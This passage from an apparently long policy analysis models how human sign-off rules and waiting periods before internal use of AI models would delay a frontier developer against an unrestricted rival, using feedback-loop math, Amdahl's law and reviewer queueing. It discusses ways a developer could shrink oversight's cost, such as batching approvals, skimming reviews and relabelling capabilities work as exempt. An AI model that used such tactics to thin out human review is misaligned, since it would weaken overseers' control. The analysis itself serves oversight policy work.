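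A slower takeoff would not necessarily reduce the number of days lost to waiting. By the formula given earlier, a company would lose less each day but for longer, and the two effects roughly cancel if AI ends up speeding up research by the same factor. The delay would, however, be a smaller share of the race. Losing four months would be a serious setback if the race ended next summer but a modest one if it lasted until 2029.

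ronbodkin's variant, like the original, assumes that computing power grows at a projected rate regardless of progress. ronbodkin considers this reasonable over about two years unless the market crashes. But a developer that released its models later than a rival could lose customers, and with them the money for chips, and the simulation leaves that loss out. This omission matters most if the approval requirement delays sales as well as research.

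The simulations also assume compliance. The AI Futures Project says that enforcing the nine-month version would require auditors to judge whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with practice, and would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring. If staff could pass off some capabilities research as exempt work, the developer bound by the rule would fall behind by less than the figures suggest, but the rule would also be less effective.

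The delays in the table all assume that the reviewer approves. A refusal would resemble what elifland and romeo call a freeze, a rule that bars a company from using models above a chosen level of capability for AI research. The developer would be stuck at the level of its last approved model until the reviewer accepted a new submission. The simulations can't show how often refusals would happen, and there is no experience to draw on yet. Anthropic announced its 14-day rule only on 30 November 2026, and that trial will test a fixed wait without a reviewer.

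### Review alongside testing

When a review overlaps with tests that the developer would have run anyway, it adds only the excess:

$$u = \max(0,\; R - T)$$

Here $u$ is the added delay per decision, $R$ is the number of days from the request to the decision, and $T$ is the number of days the developer would have kept the model out of research for its own tests. A reviewer can seldom finish before the tests end, since the last result may be decisive. But a reviewer who reads the results as they come in may need only a few days after the last one. At the rates in the table for a 14-day wait, three extra days per generation would delay SAR by about three days and TED-AI by about six. This extrapolates to a shorter wait than any simulated in the work cited here, but it suggests that a prompt reviewer could add little delay.

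The review can start even earlier. annawang points out that the review period could begin at the first checkpoint of a training run, at the final one, or at any that sufficiently resembles the model the company finally uses. If the reviewer receives a representative checkpoint ten days before training ends, a ten-day review will finish on the day the model is ready.

annawang's preferred rule is stricter. The developer files a short fingerprint of each checkpoint's exact weights with an auditor, and each checkpoint then waits its own full term. The finished model still has to wait, but staff can already use the version from ten days before. They are then behind by ten days of training, which is usually far less than a generation. The loss would be larger if the final days of training taught the model something important for research.

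Patel's amendment would instead lengthen the wait. If a company tests a model for 30 days before releasing it and the required 90 days begin only at release, its researchers wait 120 days.

How much the review can overlap with existing tests depends on how long developers now test a model before using it themselves. Testing for public release is a poor guide to this, because some of it may happen while the model is already helping with research, too late to overlap with a review that must finish before internal use. Amodei wants a risk assessment before each internal deployment, and the review could run during that assessment, but the assessment itself would then delay the developer. annawang expects the assessment period to grow, because short tests are unlikely to reveal some problems of more capable models, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among many agents working together.

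## Why can a short delay grow when AI improves AI?

In the simulated waiting periods, each day of waiting delayed the first milestone by about a day and later milestones by about two days. The extra delay comes from the software feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research on algorithms and better algorithms improve AI without any new chips. A developer working with slightly older models makes slightly less progress in each cycle. The total extra delay depends on how strong the loop is, which researchers still disagree about.

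### When does the loop speed up?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder because the easy improvements are gone. Suppose it takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first of these, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the work keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling takes 25% less time than the one before.

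So the loop speeds up if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson capture this in one number:

$$r = \frac{\text{doublings of software efficiency}}{\text{doublings of cumulative research}}$$

Cumulative research is all the effort that has gone into the field so far. Each doubling takes less time than the last if $r$ is above 1, the same time if $r$ is exactly 1, and more time if $r$ is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, which is 35% longer for an $r$ of 0.7 and 37% shorter for an $r$ of 3.

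The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated an $r$ of about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because better software also makes AI more capable, and then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the loop would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025), uses a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates after AI takes over the research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts that chance at about 50%.

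*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, cites central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1. The estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was also growing fast, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. But most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would raise $r$.

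People who agree that $r$ is above 1 can still disagree about how quickly progress would speed up. Davidson and Houlden account for limited chips and for researchers getting in each other's way. With their median values, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the last, so software would have to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubled. Chan and colleagues leave out limits on compute and data, and find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the pace doubles after two or three doublings. If that continued, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

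Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand the results or check their safety, so their figures fit the unrestricted rival better than a developer that must wait for approval.

### What a lag costs

Suppose that AI help doubles the speed of research every $D$ days, so that the speed on day $t$ is $F(t) = F_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$. A developer whose models are $d$ days old works at the speed of $d$ days ago. As a share of full speed, that is

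$$\frac{F(t-d)}{F(t)} = 2^{-d/D}$$

| Age of the models in use | Speed doubles every 365 days | Every 180 days | Every 60 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 99% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 14 days | 97% | 95% | 85% | 72% |
| 60 days | 89% | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 90 days | 84% | 71% | 35% | 13% |

A 60-day wait reduces research speed by a fifth when speed doubles twice a year, and by half when it doubles every two months. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, partly for reasons other than AI, which suggests that frontier research is still closer to the left side of the table.

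The losses on the right don't last as long, however, because the doublings come sooner. Under the earlier formula for short lags, each doubling of research speed adds about 10 days of delay with a 14-day wait and about 40 days with a 60-day wait, no matter how quickly the doubling happens. The simulated delays are longer for later milestones because research speed has doubled more times by then.

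The table probably overstates the loss somewhat. $D$ should count only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, because a developer using older models still has its current chips and staff. Its own models also improve more slowly than its rival's, so the gap between its newest model and the one it is allowed to use is smaller than it would be at the rival's pace.

A single 14-day pause in all research leaves the developer on the same path, 14 days late, however strong the loop is. The delay grows when the wait recurs with every generation, and each wait holds back more progress than the last if each new model improves on its predecessor by a larger factor. This increase from one wait to the next is one reason $k$ can exceed 1 in the accounting formula given earlier.

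A delay could also grow because it postpones sales and so reduces revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models revenue as a second loop, in which better models bring in money to pay for more chips and data. With that loop, even a single pause can set a developer back by more than the length of the pause. But the developer can also catch up a little after it resumes, because chips ordered long ago still arrive on schedule, and it may have more of them than its rival had at the same stage.

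### When generations get shorter

The loop may also shorten the time it takes to develop each generation of models. Suppose the first takes six months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. Suppose also that a review adds half a month to each generation and, for now, that research stops during the review.

| Generation | Length without review | Review as a share of that length |
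|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 8% |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 12% |
| 3 | 2.9 months | 17% |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 24% |
| 5 | 1.4 months | 35% |
| 6 | 1.0 month | 50% |

By the eighth generation, the review would take longer than the work it approves. Six generations take 17.6 months without review and 20.6 months with it, so six half-month reviews put the bound developer three months behind. But on these assumptions, all of the rival's later generations, even an infinite number, would take only another 2.4 months, so the rival would finish them all before the bound developer finished its sixth.

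That can't happen in practice, because training runs don't shrink to nothing. If no generation can take less than a month, the rival is three generations ahead. The lead shrinks further if research continues with the previous model during the review. If that model works at 70% of the new one's pace, each half-month review delays the work by 0.15 months. Six reviews delay it by 0.9 months, which leaves the rival a little less than one generation ahead. The outcome depends at least as much on what researchers can do while they wait as on how long the review takes.

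### Training time as a comparison

Nobody has yet observed a sign-off rule in a fast feedback loop, but training causes a similar delay. Each new model has to be trained before it can help with research, and that takes time however good the ideas behind it are. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how much this would slow the loop, using two methods that give quite different answers.

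In the theoretical analysis, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training runs must also get shorter to keep up with faster research, and the developer can use one extra doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. That raises the number of doublings needed from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If progress would otherwise have accelerated so fast that its pace doubled with every doubling of efficiency, the number needed rises from one to two, and the slowdown is much larger.

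The other method is a spreadsheet simulation that starts when AI has just taken over all the research and a training run still takes 100 days. Retraining then makes the explosion last about three times as long, for example 16 months instead of five. If training runs have already shrunk to 30 days by then, the explosion lasts about twice as long. The 20% figure is much lower because it assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, well before AI takes over completely.

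A fixed review period is closer to the simulation in this respect, because better algorithms can shorten a training run but don't make a person read faster. If the review stays at 14 days while the rest of the cycle speeds up, it will take a growing share of each cycle, so 20% could be too low for a very fast loop. The threefold slowdown is too high, though, because it compares 100 days of training with no training time. An unrestricted rival also has to train its models, and adding 14 days to 100 is a much smaller change.

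Davidson and Houlden later included retraining in their wider set of simulations, where it made almost no difference. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. In many of these simulations, progress accelerates slowly or not at all. When progress slows, retraining makes the slowdown milder because companies can return to longer training runs.

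A developer could also make up for time spent on review by training for less time. Cutting a 90-day run by 14 days gives up about 16% of its computation. At the rate Chan and colleagues use, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, software progress would take about a month to offset that, so accepting the 14-day delay loses less time. If efficiency doubled every month, offsetting it would take about a week, and the shorter run would be the better choice. In a very fast loop, the developer could therefore avoid part of the delay by shortening its training run.

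### Delay as a limit on acceleration

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the loop from the time it takes to go around it. The strength is a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a better model could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if the expression is above 1, and its effect dies out if the expression is below 1.

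The time around the loop, $\tau$, doesn't appear in this formula. A longer review by itself can't turn a loop that amplifies improvements into one that fades. But it does limit how fast the amplification can go. As research gets faster, the growth rate of an improvement's effect approaches

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

and more chips or researchers can't raise it beyond that point unless they also strengthen the loop or shorten the cycle.

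Burtsev uses half a year as a plausible value for $\tau$. Adding 14 days would lower the limit by about 7%, and adding 60 days would lower it by about 25%. The same delay has little effect when research is slow. In Burtsev's slow baseline, human-level AI would take 24 years without feedback. With that baseline and an $\mathcal{R}$ just above 1, a 60-day delay reduces the growth rate by only about 1%. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured $\mathcal{R}$ at a real company.

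Review can also weaken the loop itself. Burtsev lists human review among the bottlenecks that can lower $\chi$ as the volume of research rises. A late approval delays the developer by some days, but if reviewers can't keep up and some good ideas never reach the next model, $\mathcal{R}$ falls. If $\mathcal{R}$ started at 1.2, losing one sixth of the gains would lower it to 1, and the loop would stop amplifying improvements.

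*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds a similar speed limit in a different model. With $r$ above 1 and no delay, the model's equations give infinite capability in a finite time. Any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research, however short, prevents this. Growth is still faster than exponential, and in the long run each delay period multiplies the exponent of capability by $r$. The time to reach a very distant level of capability is then roughly proportional to the delay. If a rival needs 90 days to put an improvement to use and the bound developer needs 104, the bound developer takes about 16% longer to reach that level, or some two months more for every year the rival needs. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord also treats the time around the loop as a neglected but pivotal quantity.

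### The same delay, a wider gap

Even if the delay in days stays constant, the capability gap widens as progress speeds up, and in a strong feedback loop it can widen a great deal. If a developer is always 30 days behind its rival and software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the rival's software is about 16% more efficient on any given day. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same 30-day delay makes the rival's software about 4.6 times as efficient.

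This gap eventually shrinks. Davidson and colleagues point out that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, because progress eventually runs into physical limits. The gap in capability is widest where the curve is steepest. As the rival's progress then flattens out, a developer that is 30 days behind catches up in capability, even if it never makes up the 30 days.

### If returns diminish fast

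The loop may also be too weak for any of this to matter much. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched. At that rate, progress can still speed up, but only with more chips, people or data. However, this figure has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

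Even then, the acceleration might be temporary. AI could become very good at improving some parts of the training process but remain little help with others, which would hold back the rest. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of the possible efficiency, further work can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to produce growth spurts. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement could set off an intelligence explosion but probably won't.

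If the loop fades, a delay stays close to its original length and matters less over time. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, a half-month review takes up 25% of the first doubling whether the loop speeds up or fades. Over the next three doublings, that share rises to 33%, 44% and 59% if the loop speeds up, and falls to 17%, 11% and 7% if it fades. Repeated waits still add up when the loop fades, but each one sets the developer back by a smaller fraction of a doubling.

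A fading loop can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software doubles in a month when AI first takes over the research, and $r$ is only 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. A 60-day wait would be longer than each of the first three doublings. If the race between the two developers is decided in those first few months, the later slowdown won't help the slower developer much.

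## How far does one human step limit an automated process?

A human review that takes a fixed amount of time becomes a larger share of each research cycle as AI speeds up the other steps, and it limits how fast the whole cycle can go. Computer engineers have known this limit since the 1960s as Amdahl's law.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued that connecting many processors to work on one problem would speed up computers less than many engineers expected, because part of the work in a typical program has to happen in sequence. He estimated that 40% of the instructions that computers executed went to organising data, and that even a specialised machine could probably cut this by little more than half. That overhead alone would limit the speedup from extra processors to between five and seven times.

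Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law*, writes out the formula that now carries Amdahl's name, which is equivalent to

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the original time spent on the sequential part, $N$ is how many times faster the rest becomes, and $S$ is the overall speed-up. However large $N$ gets, $S$ stays below $1/s$. If 1% of the original time goes to work that can't be sped up, the whole process can't become more than 100 times faster.

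Suppose a research cycle takes people 100 days, and a sign-off rule adds two days during which all work stops until someone makes a decision. AI then speeds up the research but not the decision.

| AI makes the research | Rival's cycle | Bound developer's cycle | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 100 days | 102 days | 2% |
| 2 times faster | 50 days | 52 days | 4% |
| 5 times faster | 20 days | 22 days | 10% |
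| 20 times faster | 5 days | 7 days | 40% |
| 100 times faster | 1 day | 3 days | 200% |
| 250 times faster | 0.4 days | 2.4 days | 500% |

The bound developer's cycle can never become more than 51 times faster than its original 102 days. The rival's has no such limit.

Review takes two days in every row. If a milestone takes 40 consecutive cycles, sign-off delays it by 80 days at any speed, before any compounding. The rival needs 4,000 days for those cycles without AI, 200 days at 20 times the speed and 40 days at 100 times. The delay would hardly matter without AI, but at 100 times the speed it is twice as long as the rival needs to reach the milestone.

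The table assumes that the rival has no slow human steps of its own, which isn't true of any company today. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* uses Amdahl's law to argue that such limits will prevent a sudden takeoff. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day for them.

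If the rival's staff also spend two days per cycle on decisions, the rival's cycle takes three days at 100 times the speed. Adding two days for sign-off would then make the bound developer's cycle 67% longer than the rival's, rather than 200%.

That protection may not last, because an unrestricted company can automate its human steps as AI improves. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer already checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. A company can automate more of its checking, but not a decision that the law reserves for a person.

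### The dispute over AI 2027

A ceiling of 51 times would not affect any company now, but some forecasts go far beyond it. One is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which the AI Futures Project used in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need, without AI help or more training compute, to get from an AI that matches the best programmers to superintelligence. Their median estimates for the steps add up to more than a century. They expected AI to shorten this to about a year by speeding up algorithmic progress 5 times at the start and 2,000 times by the end. The group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025, but the debate over the old forecast applies to any forecast of very large speed-ups.

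Newman (2025) objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speeds are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the work. Besides running experiments, people building a model clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Suppose there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at another 40. If it gives little help with the last ten, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and research can't go more than 100 times faster.

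In the discussion below the post, the comment *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* suggested that AI might be best at the step that slows people down. Suppose people can do 199 tasks in a year but need 100 years for one more. An AI that took twice as long over the 199 but did the hard one 100 times faster would finish in about two years. The argument holds only if one serial task dominates human research, and Newman doubts that any does. If the work consists of many different activities, an AI that is superb at most of them is still held back by the ones that remain slow.

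Another commenter gave a stronger reply, pointing out that the forecast's later milestones require AI that can do the whole job of the best human researchers, 30 times faster. Such an AI would not be incompetent at a tenth of the skills. Even if it were only slightly better than people at Newman's last ten activities, it would still do them 30 times faster, which raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. Newman accepted that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones. The remaining dispute was over how long it would take to reach an AI without weak spots, and how far computing power would limit it.

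This reply defends the forecast by assuming that AI eventually does every step. That assumption fails for a developer that needs human sign-off, because a person must still do one step however capable the AI becomes. Newman's argument is therefore stronger against such a developer than against the forecast it was written to criticise.

### Better experiments need fewer approvals

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered this objection. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. By Amdahl's formula, research could go at most twice as fast. But if AI also chose much better experiments, each one would teach the company more, and progress could more than double. Newman replied that progress isn't simply the product of two factors, so good choices can't make up for every slow step.

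Where this answer holds, it also helps the bound developer. Suppose AI makes progress 20 times faster toward the milestone that needs 40 cycles of 100 days. If the whole gain comes from faster cycles, the rival runs 40 cycles of five days and finishes in 200 days, while the bound developer takes 280. If AI instead makes each cycle five times faster and four times as valuable, ten cycles of 20 days are enough. The rival still takes 200 days, but the bound developer needs only ten approvals and takes 220, so its delay falls from 80 days to 20.

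The competitive cost of sign-off is high if AI speeds up research by running through the same steps more quickly, and much lower if it needs fewer steps. A forecast of faster progress therefore doesn't determine the cost by itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland have some evidence that better choices of experiments could matter a great deal. They asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was about six times, of which they attribute roughly a factor of three to choosing experiments well. The survey was very small, the respondents were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the answers are about differences among people, not what AI can do.

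### When fast work replaces slow work

Amdahl's formula also assumes that the amount of slow work per result stays fixed, but people can often reduce it by doing more of the fast work. For example, a team that used to spend a week debating which of two designs was better can have agents build both and compare them. In such cases, the formula underestimates the speed-up.

Kwa uses the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic to show how large the difference can be. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work. They would do twice as much of it and need only twice as much code. Code per person rose eightfold, so results can't require the two kinds of work in fixed proportions.

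If code can partly replace other work, a standard economic model gives a gain for the researcher of

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

where $M$ is the rise in code output and $\beta$ is the share of time that used to go to coding. This is above the twofold ceiling that Amdahl's formula gives for the same half-and-half split. Kwa finds that the result hardly changes with how easily one kind of work replaces the other. It stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range.

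Much of the eightfold rise may be padding, since AI tends to write longer code and people now make tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's rough correction for length lowers the rise to about 4.4 times. That weakens the estimate of the gain, but a rise of that size still rules out the rigid link. For the rise to be only twofold, three quarters of the code would have to add nothing.

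A legal requirement restores the rigid link at one point. Agents can build both designs to avoid a debate, but no amount of code counts as an approval. Economists call such inputs perfect complements, and Kwa compares them to left and right shoes. The research that may go ahead is

$$Y = \min(W,\; b \cdot A)$$

where $W$ is the research that the agents could carry out, $A$ is the number of approvals, and $b$ is how much research each approval covers. Once approvals are the limit, raising $W$ achieves nothing. The number of approvals depends on the reviewers, which matters most if every experiment needs one. But the developer may still be able to raise $b$ by asking for more each time.

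### Fewer and larger requests

Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories did the equivalent in computing. They had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physics programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 times, but the team measured 1,016 to 1,021 times. They gave the larger machine larger problems, such as finer simulations, as its users normally would. The parallel work grew with the number of processors, while loading the program and other sequential steps took about as long as before.

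A bound developer can do the same with its requests. At 100 times the original speed, a two-day review of each one-day cycle triples the time. If one review covers ten cycles, the developer takes 12 days where its rival takes ten, or 20% longer. Each approval would have to cover 100 cycles to bring the delay back to the original 2%.

Gustafson's result holds only if the sequential part does not grow with the problem, and review time probably does grow. If a request ten times as large takes ten times as long to review, combining requests saves no time. If it takes three times as long, the ten cycles take 16 days, 60% longer than the rival's. A reviewer could still finish in two days by examining each experiment less closely, but that would weaken oversight.

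Asking for approval of ten experiments at once is also difficult because researchers often choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last. They have to describe in advance what they will do if the early results surprise them, or else return for another approval. Experiments that don't depend on each other are easier to combine. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect easier coding to lead to more elaborate experiments that test several variables at once, which they guess would speed up research by 1.1 to 1.5 times. Such an experiment would also need only one approval, instead of one for each of the simpler experiments it replaces.

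How far a developer can reduce the number of approvals by making each step larger depends on what the rule counts as a step. A developer can fairly easily redefine what counts as one experiment. If the rule instead requires approval for each new generation of model, the developer would have to train fewer models with a larger jump between them. Its researchers would then work with an older model for longer, and each approval would cover a bigger and less familiar change.

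### Waiting while other work goes on

These calculations assume that all work stops during the review. If other work continues, a two-day review can cause a much shorter delay. Suppose research runs 100 times faster than it used to and a milestone needs 30 one-day cycles, each followed by a two-day review. A rival that skips the reviews takes 30 days.

If each cycle depends on the one before, the bound developer takes 90 days. But if the work divides into three independent projects of ten cycles each, the developer can work on one project while the other two wait for approval. Its agents and chips are never idle, and it gets the last approval on day 32, even though the reviews take just as long.

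Real research lies somewhere in between. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls the part of research that has to happen in order its serial depth. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten a chain in which each computation needs the result of the last. Agents also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work, which limits how many can be useful at once. Faster chips or better coordination among agents can raise these limits. A mandatory review lengthens every chain, and better technology doesn't remove it. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how far AI research can be divided into parallel work, so nobody can yet say whether the bound developer would be closer to 32 days or to 90.

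Chips can also be busy without being put to their best use. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how companies already fill gaps of this kind by running one team's experiments while another team writes code or studies its results. If the most important team got all the chips instead of a fifth of them, it would go only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often sit idle while it finished coding. Once AI writes the code almost instantly, they expect the same team to go about five times faster with all the chips. They estimate that concentrating chips in this way would speed up research as a whole by 1.5 to 3 times.

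A two-day review after each experiment would bring the gaps back. The developer could fill them with less important projects, as companies do now, but would lose some of the benefit of concentrating on the best one. That loss would be small if the company had several equally promising projects, and large if its progress depended on a single line of work.

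## What would sign-off on every experiment cost?

A company that needs one approval per model generation can put twenty people on that decision, and the delay is however long they take. If every experiment needs approval, the company also needs enough reviewers to make decisions as fast as its AI agents submit requests. With too few reviewers, the delay grows for as long as the shortage lasts.

### When a queue stops clearing

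The reviewers' load is the amount of review work that arrives, divided by the amount they can do:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda \cdot m}{c \cdot h}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of requests per day, $m$ is the minutes each one takes, $c$ is the number of reviewers and $h$ is the minutes each reviewer can work per day. Suppose agents propose 200 experiments a day and each takes 30 minutes to review. That is 100 hours of work a day, or 12.5 people reviewing for eight hours each. At 2,000 experiments a day, it would take 125 people. If people can concentrate on reviews for only five hours a day, the company needs 20 reviewers for 200 experiments a day and 200 reviewers for 2,000.

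When the load is above 1, requests arrive faster than reviewers can decide on them. Ten reviewers can handle 160 of the 200 daily requests, so the backlog grows by 40 every working day. After 20 working days, the backlog is 800 requests and a new request waits five days. After 60 working days, the wait is 15 days, even though each review takes the same time as before.

A load just below 1 also causes waits, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and some reviews run long. A standard queueing model, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely, gives these long-run averages for 200 requests a day:

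| Reviewers | Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 104% | Grows without limit |
| 13 | 96% | 51 minutes |
| 14 | 89% | 12 minutes |
| 16 | 78% | 2 minutes |

Adding two reviewers can turn a queue that never clears into one that adds little delay. So during working hours, a company with a few spare reviewers loses little more than the half hour each review takes.

A real queue wouldn't grow forever, because agents stop submitting requests while they wait for an answer. If a company has 400 lines of research, and each needs the result of its last experiment before the next can be proposed, the queue can't exceed 400 requests. But ten reviewers still approve at most 160 experiments a day, and more chips or agents don't raise that limit.

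The experiments that never run are the lost work, $q$, in the accounting formula. Agents could rank their requests and put the most promising first, so the lost experiments needn't be the best ones. If progress rose with the square root of the number of experiments, for example, a company that ran a tenth as many as its rival would still progress about a third as fast.

### Nights and weekends

Someone who works nine to five on weekdays works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, but agents can work all of them. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect had 18 frontier models try to improve the training of a small language model without human help. The 153 runs lasted up to eight days. An eight-day run that starts on a Monday morning takes 192 hours, of which 48 are office hours.

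Agents that submit 200 requests a day, seven days a week, create 700 hours of review work a week. That takes 17.5 full-time reviewers, compared with 12.5 if the agents submit requests only on weekdays. At 2,000 requests a day, it takes 175 reviewers instead of 125. The delay is a bigger problem than the extra work. If all reviewers work office hours, a request submitted at a random time waits about 15 hours on average before anyone is at work, and weekends account for four-fifths of that.

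Working in shifts would remove this wait. A large team could cover nights and weekends without hiring more people, because the total amount of review stays the same, but some reviewers would have to work overnight. A small team would have to grow, since it takes more than four people to staff one desk around the clock.

The slowdown also depends on how long each experiment runs. The next table covers one line of research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, and each decision takes 45 minutes, including a short wait in the queue.

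| Length of each experiment | Per week without sign-off | With reviewers around the clock | With reviewers in office hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 168 | 96 | 25 |
| 6 hours | 28 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 day | 7 | 6.8 | 5 |

If reviewers sign off only during office hours, a chain of one-hour experiments takes almost seven times as long, but a chain of day-long experiments takes only 1.4 times as long. A long experiment that starts in the afternoon runs overnight, whereas a short one finishes soon after the reviewers go home, and the next has to wait until they return.

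### How many requests would there be?

No frontier developer appears to have published how many experiments it runs per day, so 200 and 2,000 are only illustrations. OpenAI said in September that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were the highest since it began tracking them in January 2025. It gave no absolute number, and noted that its computing power had also grown significantly.

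Data from an ordinary software company suggest that 200 requests a day is not a lot. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The 246 developers who were active both before the order and in April 2026 opened about 49 pull requests each that month, or some 400 a day in total. Pull requests are proposed code changes that normally wait for a review. A frontier developer may run fewer experiments than it makes code changes, but this company has only several hundred people in research and development.

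The review load can also be estimated per researcher, without knowing the total. OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 workdays for each human workday. If an agent proposes one experiment per eight hours of running time, a researcher's agents make about three requests a day. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them takes a little over an hour and a half, about a fifth of the researcher's day. If an agent proposes one every two hours, review takes more than six hours a day. The ratio of agent to human time is rising quickly. Before June, agents' total running time was below human working time.

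### Time taken away from research

The people best able to judge an experiment are usually researchers, so signing off on experiments takes time from their own work. The November takeoff model by ronbodkin represents this trade-off by dividing researchers' time among implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. ronbodkin then considers a form of pacing that gives researchers more work, assuming a rule that requires human accountability and understanding.

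The model's dates for TED-AI are February 2029 in the slower version and June 2027 in the faster one. Extra work pushes these dates back to the extent that it takes researchers away from tasks that move research forward. In Tadepalli's equation, progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, so if sign-off takes a fifth of researchers' time, progress slows by about 12%. Counting from mid-November 2026, that delays the February 2029 date by three to four months and the June 2027 date by about one. If sign-off takes half their time, the delays are about a year and about three months. These are rough estimates, not results from ronbodkin's model. They leave out compounding, which would make the delays longer, and they treat people as the only source of labour, though agents already do part of the work.

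The amount of work sign-off adds also seems to depend on which date is right. In the slower version, AI remains poor at telling whether a better score is meaningful, so people would presumably have to judge many experiments anyway, and signing off on those would take little extra time. In the faster version, AI soon judges experiments well by itself, so human approval becomes a separate task that an unrestricted rival can skip.

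### What happened when AI wrote more code

Nobody has tested sign-off for every experiment, but software companies have faced a similar problem, because AI lets them write code faster than people can review it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

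The company dealt with this mostly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

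The number of commented reviews held steady at three a month as the volume rose, which suggests that people did not do much more careful reviewing. A sign-off rule would prevent the company from handing decisions to software. If the rule also required a careful review of each experiment, the company would have to hire more reviewers or run fewer experiments.

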